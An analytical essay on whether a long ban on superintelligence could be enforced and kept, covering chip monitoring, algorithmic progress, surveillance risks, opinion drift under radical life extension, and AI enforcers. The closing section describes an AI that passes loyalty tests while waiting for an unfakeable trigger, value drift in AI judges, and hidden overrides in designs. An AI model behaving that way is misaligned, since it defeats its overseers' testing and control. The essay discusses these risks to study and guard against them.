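A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the large transmission lines it needs and the heat it gives off. Sixteen H100s use only about 11 kilowatts, about as much as a powerful home charger for an electric car. To find clusters that small, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory registration and informants, all of which have gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

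Years of clean inspections would therefore be good evidence against a large secret project but weak evidence against a small one. That is acceptable as long as superintelligence requires a large project. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. They envisage a halt of perhaps decades, and say they aim for it to last as long as necessary, but concede that "that may not be practical".

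### How fast the target shrinks

Algorithmic progress makes the inspectors' job harder every year because better methods need less computation to reach a given AI capability. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year, and note that the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, over ten years. A job that takes 1,000 chips today would fit on a single chip after a little over six years.

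Newer estimates fall on both sides of that figure. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single ability scale. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. They found that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, or ninefold if one follows the models with the most efficient methods. These estimates are very uncertain, and the results for the sixfold figure range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

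In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models with and without particular innovations, measured the compute saved and extrapolated to larger models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year, so the threefold figure is a reasonable middle estimate. The next table shows what each rate would mean if it continued.

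| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Total fall in ten years | Work of 100,000 chips fits on 16 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1,700-fold | 12 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 59,000-fold | 8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 60 million-fold | 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient methods | 9-fold | 3.5 billion-fold | 4 years |

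The ten-year figures in the bottom rows are implausible as forecasts, since such a trend would presumably hit some limit first. But even at the slowest rate, a project that satellites can see today would fall below the treaty's 16-chip limit in twelve years.

If progress were steady, the coalition would at least have warning. By supervising medium-sized training runs, the technical body would learn how much AI could do with a given amount of computation, and it could lower the limits to match. A sudden jump would give much less warning. The usual example is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. Scher and colleagues put the saving in computation from the transformer at 7.2-fold, citing *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier paper from Ho's group. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same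 paper for a sixtyfold saving.

Their experiments suggest why such figures vary so much. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computation as the design it replaced to reach a low level of performance. They estimate that it needed about a 77th as much at the scale of the largest projects in 2017. At a threefold yearly rate, an eightfold jump equals about two years of ordinary progress and a 77-fold jump about four, and either gain would come all at once.

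Somebody might also find a quite different way of building AI that doesn't need large amounts of computation. Inspectors could then watch every AI data centre in the world and still miss a project that used it. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not be robust to such a discovery.

### When AI speeds up AI research

These rates mostly come from a period when researchers had little help from AI. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic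 using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3-fold and threefold.

METR measured capabilities, not the cost of training, so its result does not translate directly into the rates above. If algorithmic progress had accelerated in the same proportion, though, a threefold yearly fall in cost would have become about eightfold. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement. Outsiders cannot judge this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, partly to avoid helping other developers speed up.

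This matters for a ban because the MIRI draft assumes that existing models are fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, judged in August 2025 that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that if a model could largely automate AI research, governments would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained, which would be far more intrusive. METR found that Anthropic's staff still used AI mainly as an assistant, so models have not reached that point. But they are closer to it than they were in August 2025, and a treaty signed today would probably have to restrict the use of some existing models.

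### Intelligence on twelve watts

We don't know how little hardware and power general intelligence could eventually need, but the human brain shows that about 1.4 kilograms and about 12 watts is enough. By comparison, a single H100 GPU uses 700 watts.

*Close the Gates* (Aguirre 2024) very roughly estimates the brain's computing power at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At those rates, thirty years of learning takes about 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the lower figure is the treaty's limit for a training run. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is more than the top of Aguirre's range, and they use as much power as 900 brains. On this estimate, the treaty already lets people own enough unmonitored hardware to run a mind like ours. They don't know how to do it, and in the long run the ban depends on nobody finding out.

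The comparison has several weaknesses. Nobody knows how well FLOP measure what neurons do. A machine as intelligent as one person is also not a superintelligence. And a newborn's brain has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. Finding something equivalent might take a huge amount of computation, though it would only have to be done once.

Hardware that uses little power can still be very hard to make. A phone runs on a few watts, but only a handful of factories can produce its processor. If efficient AI needed hardware of that kind, governments might be able to keep monitoring factories long after they had lost track of individual computers. Brains grow without a factory, though, so efficient AI may not always need such hardware. Monitoring factories would work only while chipmaking remained difficult and concentrated.

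A civilisation that had already achieved radical life extension would have more trouble finding and stopping builders than ours would. It would probably have better computers, and it would almost certainly know more about the brain, because living for a thousand years in good health requires medicine that keeps the brain working. Scher and colleagues would allow restrictions on research into brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. But people with 1,400-year lives might depend on some of that research to stay alive. A scientist curious about how minds work could also spend two hundred years on the problem.

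### From cheap training to a police state

Some opponents of a long pause conclude from these trends that a pause would lead to tyranny. They argue that as training gets cheaper, the number of possible builders grows from a few companies to every government and eventually to private individuals. All of them would be tempted to break the ban, because doing so might make them extremely rich. Governments have not even managed to get rid of tax havens, where the rewards for refusing to cooperate are much smaller.

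Controls on hardware would not help for long. If a ban made computers ten times as expensive but their price kept halving every two and a half years, they would be back at the old price in a little over eight years. After 25 years of such halving, hardware equivalent to the treaty's 16 H100s would cost about $500 instead of $500,000. Governments would therefore have to stop chips and methods from improving. New methods often come from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping them would mean controlling what scientists study and say in every country. The opponents think only a world government with very intrusive powers could do this, and that it might have to go to war with countries that refused to join. They conclude, while admitting uncertainty, that a ban could hardly last more than a few decades without a global police state. They also expect the harm to outlast the ban, noting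 that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

Bostrom made a more general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anybody could have made them at home from common materials. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make civilisation's devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world where the police cannot reliably prevent serious crimes, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would be willing to destroy civilisation.

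Bostrom illustrates what leaving that condition might involve with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone would have to wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send a continuous recording to computers, which would pass anything suspicious to human officers, who could send a drone or the police. Bostrom acknowledges that a government could easily abuse such a system, but argues that going without one could be worse if someone invented a sufficiently dangerous technology.

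Home-made nuclear bombs would be dangerous because a small number of people want to kill on a huge scale, but a cheap superintelligence could be just as dangerous in the hands of a kind person who was wrongly sure they had made it safe. The authorities would therefore have to watch sincere optimists as well as would-be murderers, which means watching many more people.

Defenders of a ban accept part of this argument. Scher and colleagues write that if algorithmic progress continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether governments could monitor all of those computers, and certain that doing so would not be morally desirable. Defenders and opponents disagree about whether governments could stop the research before then, and whether they could do so without the powers that opponents fear.

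### Could the limits on research stay narrow?

The main reply to the police-state argument is that very few people know how to build the most advanced AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff in total, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could keep in touch with 5,000 people without becoming police states. They could also pay them to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

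This is a good reply for the first few decades. Whether it holds for longer depends on which group of people governments need to watch. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. While a project needs a hundred experts and a giant data centre, governments need to watch only the few hundred critical people. If one competent person could build superintelligence on cheap hardware, they would have to watch everyone with basic technical knowledge.

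Skills can also die out. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends so much on unwritten knowledge that the world could partly "uninvent" them if designers stopped working for long enough. If that is also true of AI, a ban on teaching and practising the most advanced methods might become easier to enforce as the experts died. Long lives would delay this. With ordinary lifespans, all of today's 5,000 experts would be dead within about a century. At a 0.07% yearly risk of death, about 3,500 would still be alive after 500 years, badly out of practice but able to remember what had worked.

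American nuclear secrecy is a hopeful precedent. Since 1946, the law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. This rule is in tension with free speech, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Even so, the United States has kept the rule for eighty years without becoming a police state. Cryptography is a discouraging precedent. The American government controlled it as a military technology until 1996, but relaxed those controls after strong encryption had spread around the world.

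Someone who knows how to design a nuclear bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce, whereas someone who knows an encryption method needs only an ordinary computer. Advanced AI is currently more like the bomb, because the chips are scarce. As training gets cheaper, it becomes more like encryption, and a narrow secrecy law would then be almost the only barrier to building it.

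### How much would a research ban slow things down?

A second reply is that the opponents assume costs will keep falling as they have done, when a research ban is meant to stop that. Gundlach and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They attribute 88% of the progress they could explain (on a logarithmic scale) to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. They estimate that all the innovations since 2012 have together reduced the computation needed to train small models less than a hundredfold. Researchers who could only do small experiments might therefore make slower progress, and might not recognise an important discovery. Gundlach and colleagues expect that regulatory limits on computation could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

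So a ban could plausibly make the computation needed for superintelligence fall far more slowly than threefold a year, but to last for centuries it would have to make the fall extremely slow. Suppose superintelligence would take 100,000 chips with today's methods, and the ban would be at risk of failing once 16 were enough. If the computation needed fell by 10% a year, it would reach that point in 83 years. At 1% a year, it would take about 870. To keep the requirement above 16 chips for 1,400 years, governments would have to hold the fall to about 0.6% a year, compared with 67% under the threefold estimate.

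A single unexpected discovery could also use up much of that margin. A 77-fold efficiency gain like the transformer's is equivalent to about seven centuries of progress at 0.6% a year. A ban would make such discoveries rarer, but it would have to prevent nearly all of them, including those made by people working on something else.

Some more efficient methods might come from research that the ban's supporters want. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that researchers could find such methods by studying how existing language models work. Understanding these models is also one of the main hopes for making AI safe. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that researchers would understand enough to build much more efficient AI long before they reached the full understanding that safety requires. A civilisation that wanted to lift its ban one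 day would therefore have to allow research that might make the ban fail, while one that wanted a permanent ban would have a reason to forbid safety research as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares are among the ban's strongest supporters, but they come close to agreeing with its opponents on this point. They think that holding humanity at its present level of competence for ever would probably take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". This counts heavily against a permanent ban that people enforce on each other, but not against their own proposal, which is for a temporary ban.

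Governments could gain more time by dismantling the world's AI chips and the industry that makes them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else time to notice. They decided against this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. A civilisation planning for centuries might choose differently, since watching for new chip factories is much less intrusive than watching scientists. The approach would still depend on powerful AI needing advanced chips, which may not always be true, since the brain works without them.

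### Which path carries the greater risk of tyranny?

Scher and colleagues also answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the present race is more dangerous. They think that if a private company built a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted, between one and ten people might control it, and they could become impossible to remove. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. They propose limiting this danger with narrow legal powers, openness and joint control by several countries, and they point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some research secret.

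This seems right for the next twenty years if we compare the treaty with an uncontrolled race by how much power each would give a few people, because a register of large computers is a much weaker tool of oppression than a superintelligence. Over centuries the comparison changes, because the race is a one-time risk while a surveillance system could be captured in any year. Suppose the race carried a 30% chance of permanent tyranny, and the enforcement system had a 0.1% chance each year of being captured by someone who used it to impose one. The ban would be safer for about 360 years, but over 1,400 years the chance that someone had captured the system would be 75%.

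The yearly risk would probably not stay constant either. An inspectorate that counts chips in a few hundred large buildings would be of little use to a would-be dictator, but it would become far more useful if cheaper training forced it to search homes and read scientists' messages. The danger of abuse would grow with the powers needed to enforce the ban, and both would grow fastest if governments had failed to slow the research.

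## Whether people who live for centuries would keep choosing the ban

A government needs fewer powers to enforce a ban when fewer people want to break it, so continued public support matters a great deal. Public opinion shifts when people change their minds, and when people die and others with different views replace them. Radical life extension slows this replacement, but it does not obviously stop people changing their minds, and it gives them many more centuries to do so.

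### Leaders who do not age

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the published version of their 2022 argument, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name ageing and death as one of four things that made past governments unstable. An authoritarian ruler eventually hands power to someone who may want something different, and in a democracy young voters keep replacing old ones. They list human immortality among several developments that might together stabilise the world's values without much effort from anyone, and add that much longer lives could give people a selfish reason to invest in stability.

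The main historical evidence comes from communist states. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argued that leadership succession caused most of the ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. In draft extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan concludes that for a totalitarian state "succession is the key to longevity".

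Caplan also thinks that opportunists gradually replace true believers. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he describes Mikhail Gorbachev as a "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunist" who did not see how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have saved his position. Something similar could happen to a ban on superintelligence if the people who most feared superintelligence died and left the inspectorate to people who had joined for the salary, but radical life extension could allow the founders to stay.

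The reforms after Stalin and Mao may have owed a lot to luck. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Joseph Torigian (2023) agrees that both successions brought in more reform-minded leaders, but argues, contrary to the usual account, that Khrushchev and Deng won more through prestige, manipulation and coercion than through the appeal of their policies. If he is right, a hardliner with better connections could have won instead, and each succession leaves what the next leader will want to chance.

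Ageing removes fewer rulers from power than one might expect. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described his estimate of the effect in an interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He used databases of political leaders and a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor such as age raises the yearly risk of losing power. Authoritarian rulers last about 12 years on average, and he estimated that they would last four years longer without ageing. Few of them die at home in bed, because ambitious people around them usually remove them first.

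At those rates, an authoritarian state would have about 88 rulers in 1,400 years instead of 117. If each had a 1% chance of being someone who would break the ban, abolishing old age would modestly raise the chance that none of them did, from 31% to 41%.

Caplan and Sandberg can both be right, because Stalin and Mao were far more secure than the average ruler. Each had ruled for over a quarter of a century and had destroyed his rivals, so little except old age could remove him. According to Wiblin and Harris, Caplan puts the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Over the 65 years from Stalin's death to that interview, this implies a 0.34% yearly risk of losing power, about an eighteenth of the average risk for Sandberg's ageless rulers. A ruler who faced that risk every year would still have less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,400 years.

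We also can't learn much about the most secure rulers from an average. If one ruler in fifty could become practically impossible to remove, a state that had 88 rulers in succession would have an 83% chance of getting at least one who did. Whether this helped the ban would depend on what that person wanted.

In democracies, elections and term limits remove leaders whatever their health. According to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Longer lives would therefore affect democracies mainly through the voters.

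### How fast new generations take over

If life expectancy were 1,400 years, a population of 10 billion would lose about 7 million people a year. Today's smaller population loses about 62 million a year, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. If births only replaced deaths, half the people who founded the ban would still be alive after 970 years, and they would make up half the population.

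But that result depends on how many children people have. Call the birth rate $b$, and suppose that everyone has the same yearly risk of death. The founders' share of the population after $t$ years is then

$$\text{founders' share}=e^{-bt}$$

The death rate does not appear in the formula because deaths remove founders and later-born people in equal proportion, so only births change the founders' share. The table applies the formula to a civilisation that starts with 10 billion people.

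| Births per 1,000 people a year | Founders become a minority after | Population by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (replacement) | 970 years | 10 billion |
| 2 | 350 years | 16 billion |
| 5 | 140 years | 18 billion |
| 16 (about today's world rate) | 43 years | 19 billion |

Long lives therefore slow generational change only if people have very few children. At today's birth rate, a population of 10 billion people who rarely died would grow to nearly a trillion within 300 years. If they stayed on a single planet, the founders would have to limit births. Younger citizens would surely notice that these limits also kept the founders in the majority for most of a millennium.

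New generations threaten the ban only if they support it less than the founders did. If 70% of the founders supported it and only 30% of everyone born later did, it would lose its majority at the dates in the table. Children who learned from their grandparents why the ban existed might support it just as strongly.

### Whether people change their minds

A majority of founders protects the ban only if they keep their original views, and sociologists disagree about how often adults change their views for good. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares the theory that people keep updating their opinions as they learn new things with the theory that they settle into their views early in life and then only fluctuate around them.

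Researchers can test the two theories against each other by interviewing the same people three times. If people update, their second answer should predict the third better than the first does, because any change since the first interview has lasted. If they only fluctuate around a settled view, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey tested this on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the American General Social Survey, which interviewed people every two years between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fitted the settled-view theory somewhat better. Lasting changes were rather more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues. Later work covering more than 500 of the survey's questions found stronger evidence that people form most of these views before adulthood.

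Each person in those panels took part for only about four years. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six studies that followed people for much longer and found that they do change lastingly over their lives. The changes were small compared with the differences between people, and opinions also fluctuated a good deal from year to year.

Over an eighty-year life, these findings have fairly similar implications, since most people's views stay near where they started. Over a thousand years, the implications differ enormously, because fluctuations around a fixed view cancel out while lasting changes accumulate.

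Suppose everyone's opinion shifts lastingly by 0.1 standard deviations each decade in a random direction, where one standard deviation is the typical difference between people today. The typical shift is 0.22 standard deviations after fifty years, which hardly matters, but a full standard deviation after a thousand, so people have moved as far from their original opinions as they now differ from one another. Drift at this rate would be too small to detect in a four-year survey, where it would account for about 0.4% of the variation between people.

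The danger to the ban from such drift would depend on whether people's views shifted in the same direction. Suppose 70% support the ban at the start. If everyone's views drifted independently, most of the shifts would cancel out, and support would still be about 64% after a thousand years. But opinions would be more spread out, so if 0.6% of people had been fanatically opposed at the start, 3.7% would be by then, which is about 370 million people in a population of 10 billion.

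If everyone's views drifted in the same direction at the same time, support for the ban would have a 10% chance of falling below half within a century and a 60% chance within a thousand years. New technologies can shift the views of whole populations in this way. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the examples of farming, which probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped to spread Protestantism. If the ban allowed other technologies to advance, they could change its supporters' views too, however long those supporters lived.

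These surveys include nobody older than about a hundred, and there are reasons to expect both more and less change in a very long life. A person with 1,400 years would probably go through dozens of careers, and perhaps several marriages. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Sandberg, mentioned British research in which political views were stable in middle age but became more flexible after retirement, apparently not because of dementia. Sandberg suggested that people's jobs keep their identities stable, and that very long-lived people would have to reinvent themselves repeatedly. His grandmother, who was born before the Soviet Union and outlived it, accepted his marriage to a man, remarking that these were modern times.

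It also matters why young people change their minds more. If the reason is that their brains are young, medicine that kept brains young might keep people persuadable for centuries. If the reason is that they have not yet committed to a career, a party or a circle of friends, long-lived people's views might settle at thirty and stay fixed until something disrupted their lives. Studies of people with ordinary lifespans cannot separate these explanations cleanly, because young people tend to have both young brains and few commitments.

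### A patient minority

Some people would want superintelligence badly enough to plan for it on a scale that no conspirator could today. They could spend fifty years learning the forbidden methods and another fifty rising through the inspectorate, then wait for a war to weaken enforcement. A million dollars growing at 2% a year after inflation would be worth about $20 billion after 500 years, but this would give them extra influence only if most other people spent their returns.

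Secret groups would find it hard to be that patient. If each member of a group of twenty had a 0.1% chance each year of confessing, boasting or getting caught, the chance that the group would be exposed within a century would be about 86%. For one person working alone, it would be about 10%. Long lives also give conspirators time to change their minds, and a plan that takes two centuries fails if they do. Patience is most dangerous when training is cheap enough for one person to do it alone.

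A legal campaign against the ban could be a bigger threat, because it could operate openly and would need to win only once. Reformers often die before they succeed. Susan B. Anthony, who campaigned for American women's right to vote, died in 1906, fourteen years before the constitution guaranteed it. In a long-lived civilisation, the leaders of a movement against the ban could lose every vote for three hundred years and still be alive to keep campaigning.

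### Who would want to launch early

People also differ in what they stand to gain. Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The old and the sick cannot wait for better odds, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. He notes that people's stated preferences may not follow these interests, because they disagree about how dangerous a launch would be, some care about their grandchildren or future generations, and others hope for profit or glory.

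Universal life extension would remove age as a reason to want superintelligence sooner. If the yearly risk of death is constant, a healthy person of 900 can expect as many more years as a healthy person of 30, so neither has more reason to hurry. Some people would presumably still have incurable illnesses. Poverty and unhappiness could be much more common than such illnesses, and they would still make gambling on superintelligence attractive.

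Very long lives might also produce a new group with little to lose. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become unbearably tedious, using the example of a fictional woman who had been 42 for three hundred years. If he was right, support for a launch could grow as people tired of living. Evidence from old age suggests otherwise. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The result is impressive because the patients were already ill, but it may not hold for people who have lived for centuries.

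If only some people received the treatment, the conflict would be much worse than it is today, because the untreated would have good reason to launch superintelligence soon and the treated to keep waiting. If one person in five had the treatment, the ban would protect that fifth while everyone else died waiting for medicine that superintelligence might have given them. In a democracy, the untreated majority could vote to repeal the ban, while in a dictatorship the long-lived would have to impose it by force.

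The treated minority would also be in a weak moral position. Bostrom points out that a policymaker who gives extra weight to the worst-off should generally want an earlier launch than one who counts everybody equally. The gap between their preferred launch dates grows if life extension is coming anyway, because people who die just before it arrives are far worse off than those who live to see it.

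Family ties might also turn some of the people who were treated against the ban. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to have little overall effect at present, since the old care about their grandchildren and the young care about their parents. If treatment were unequal, people who expected to live for a thousand years would have a reason to want superintelligence sooner if their parents did not expect to live that long.

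Unequal access to the treatment between countries would also weaken the international agreement, because states without it would have more to gain from cheating than states that had it. Sharing the treatment with everyone, including rivals, might therefore strengthen the ban as much as many inspectors would.

### Entrenched experts and officials

Sandberg thinks that ending ageing might do more harm in universities than in dictatorships, because professors could keep their positions for ever. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how the deaths of leading scientists affect their fields. It compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar subfields whose leading scientists lived.

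Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, former collaborators published much less in the subfield and outsiders published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version. The outsiders' additional articles drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star, and even after the death they tended to avoid subfields hostile to outside ideas. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long".

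If the result carries over, a living star scientist keeps away about one outside article in thirteen, which would slow a field down without stopping it. But these stars had led their subfields for decades at most. A newcomer to a field whose leaders had been there for 500 years would face rivals with centuries of publications, friendships and money, so the effect could be far larger. This might make a ban last longer, because outsiders would be slower to find new routes to superintelligence. They would also be slower to find new ways of making it safe, so the conditions for lifting a conditional ban would take longer to meet.

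Officials could become entrenched too. Someone who had run the inspectorate for three centuries would owe their whole career to the ban, and would probably have a say in whether it was still necessary. Sandberg also describes a "nightmare scenario" of gridlock, in which a mass of old voters look after themselves at the expense of the young. He doubts this would be stable, because the young might revolt. A ban is most likely to fail in a crisis such as a revolution.

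One reason for hope is that people may take more care over a decision when they will live with its consequences. An official who lifted the ban would probably still be alive a century later to answer for it. Memories of danger would also last longer. By 2025, eighty years after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, fewer than 100,000 officially recognised survivors were alive. If an AI disaster had led to the ban, most of those who lived through it would still be alive after 500 years. Sandberg sees some benefit in a cautious, slow-moving society when people have so much time.

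Living for centuries probably helps people keep choosing the ban, but less than one might hope. As Sandberg says, people reconstruct memories instead of replaying them. After five centuries, a witness might remember the disaster mainly as a story they had often told. Expecting to live to see the consequences doesn't guarantee caution either, since many people now save too little for a retirement they expect to reach.

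Long lives seem more likely to protect a ban from a sudden wave of enthusiasm for superintelligence than from slow changes of opinion, and they would protect a mistaken ban equally well. In the Econlib extracts, Caplan warns that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. A long-lived civilisation with a global ban might have brought about both, with good intentions.

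Sandberg's remedy for entrenchment is term limits, perhaps of a century in any one job. This could be a reasonable compromise for the inspectorate. It would have fourteen heads in 1,400 years, and if each had a 1% chance of betraying the ban, there would be an 87% chance that none did. But a bad head could still do a lot of damage in a century, so the inspectorate would also need a way to dismiss its head early.

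## Fixing the ban in place with machines or a world authority

Term limits and inspections rely on people, whose views change and whose institutions fail. A civilisation that wanted its ban to last longer than those people and institutions could give the job of enforcing it to machines that do not age, or to a single world authority that nobody could overthrow.

Either approach would be an attempt at lock-in, a state in which some feature of civilisation has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write in *AGI and Lock-in* that before lock-in it is uncertain how the feature will turn out in the long run, and that afterwards far fewer outcomes have a serious chance. Human extinction is one of their examples, so lock-in can happen without anybody intending it.

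A singleton is a single decision-making authority at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own rule. The term comes from Bostrom, who set it out in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship, a machine, or even a moral code, if everyone followed it and favoured others who did. Any of these could overcome problems that rival states fail to solve, such as arms races.

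Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would let people build an institution that pursued almost any goal for at least millions of years. One of their examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. They argue that the institution could store the goal, keep its machines working towards it, and defend itself against everyone else.

### Storing the rule

Written rules lose much of what their authors meant. We can still read the Bible, but we cannot ask its writers about technologies they never imagined. With AGI, people could store a mind instead of a text, such as a digital copy of one of the founders or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders.

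A ban on superintelligence would need such a judge more than most rules do. Suppose that in the ban's ninth century, somebody asks to copy their brain into a computer and run the copy at a thousand times normal speed. A treaty that limits FLOP might not settle whether the copy counts as superintelligence, but a judge who understood what the founders feared could decide.

Keeping the stored mind intact is the easy part. Suppose a system holds an odd number $n$ of copies of every bit, each copy has a chance $p$ of flipping during the year, and at the end of the year the system resets them all to the majority value. The chance that the majority is wrong is

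$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Even if $p$ were 1%, far higher than in real hardware, three copies would cut the yearly error rate to 0.03% and eleven would cut it to about 1 in 2.3 billion. With 31 copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in a mind of ten trillion bits after a million years would be about 1 in 38,000. More sophisticated error-correcting codes need much less storage.

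The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to spread them around the world. Running each part of a computation on several machines and passing on the most common result can provide similar protection. Finnveden and colleagues consider this step of the argument solid.

### Keeping the machines faithful

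Error correction protects stored data, but it does not stop an AI from learning something new and changing its mind. An AI enforcing the ban would have to keep learning, because people would keep finding new ways to build superintelligence. If its values were intertwined with the rest of its knowledge, as human values seem to be, some of that learning might change them.

The simplest defence against drift is to reset the machines. For a hard decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original judge and tell it only what it needs to know. Inspectors doing routine work could return to a tested state every night. Inspectors whose jobs need years of experience couldn't be reset this way, so less experienced copies would have to check their actions and examine their internal computations.

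The institution could also start several judges, give them the evidence in different orders and take a majority vote. If each of nine judges independently had a 10% chance of having drifted, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But copies of the same mind tend to make the same mistakes. If there were a 1% chance that every copy would be persuaded by the same argument, adding more judges could not bring the risk below 1%.

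Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping such arguments away from the judges. A very cautious institution could forbid certain lines of enquiry, stop progress in philosophy or, in the extreme case, halt all technological and social change, so that no new kind of case arose.

Tests of loyalty can also miss an AI that intends to misbehave but waits for a signal its testers cannot fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. The testers could not find the factors to put in a test, but the AI could check them by multiplication if they ever appeared. The proposed safeguards are extra supervision whenever such a signal appears, and tools that read an AI's intentions directly. Repeatedly resetting and testing the machines could also wrong them badly if they were conscious.

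Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about this step. They think an institution could more likely than not practically eliminate internal drift, and they know of no convincing objection, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation there could stagnate completely. They also think stability over trillions of years is more likely than not to be feasible, leaving aside interference from aliens, and they consider 20% a fairly safe minimum for that probability.

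Complete stagnation suits a permanent ban much better than a conditional one, because it would also end safety research.

### Defending the institution

If the machines keep working as intended, the last step is easier. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance whose AI systems do all its essential work, so no strike or mutiny could stop it. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten humanity mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years. Machines with other sources of energy could survive that, so the institution might keep running even after the people it was protecting had died.

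They also think this step is solid. Their main doubt is cybersecurity, since a single hack might do more damage in a very centralised world.

A dominant institution, whatever its original purpose, might have to ban superior AI because its inspectors could have trouble understanding what a much more capable system was doing, and so could not reliably supervise it. That would make a ban on superintelligence unusually easy to lock in. The ban would also be hard to lift, because lifting it would probably end the institution's dominance.

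The same technology might overcome some of the distrust between rival powers. Two governments that agreed on little else could jointly design AI systems committed to a compromise and give those systems the means to enforce it. Each would still have to be sure that the other had not hidden an override in the design.

### An enforcer close to what it forbids

The whole argument depends on AGI of roughly human level, so a civilisation would have to build what the MIRI treaty is meant to prevent and then run it on a large scale.

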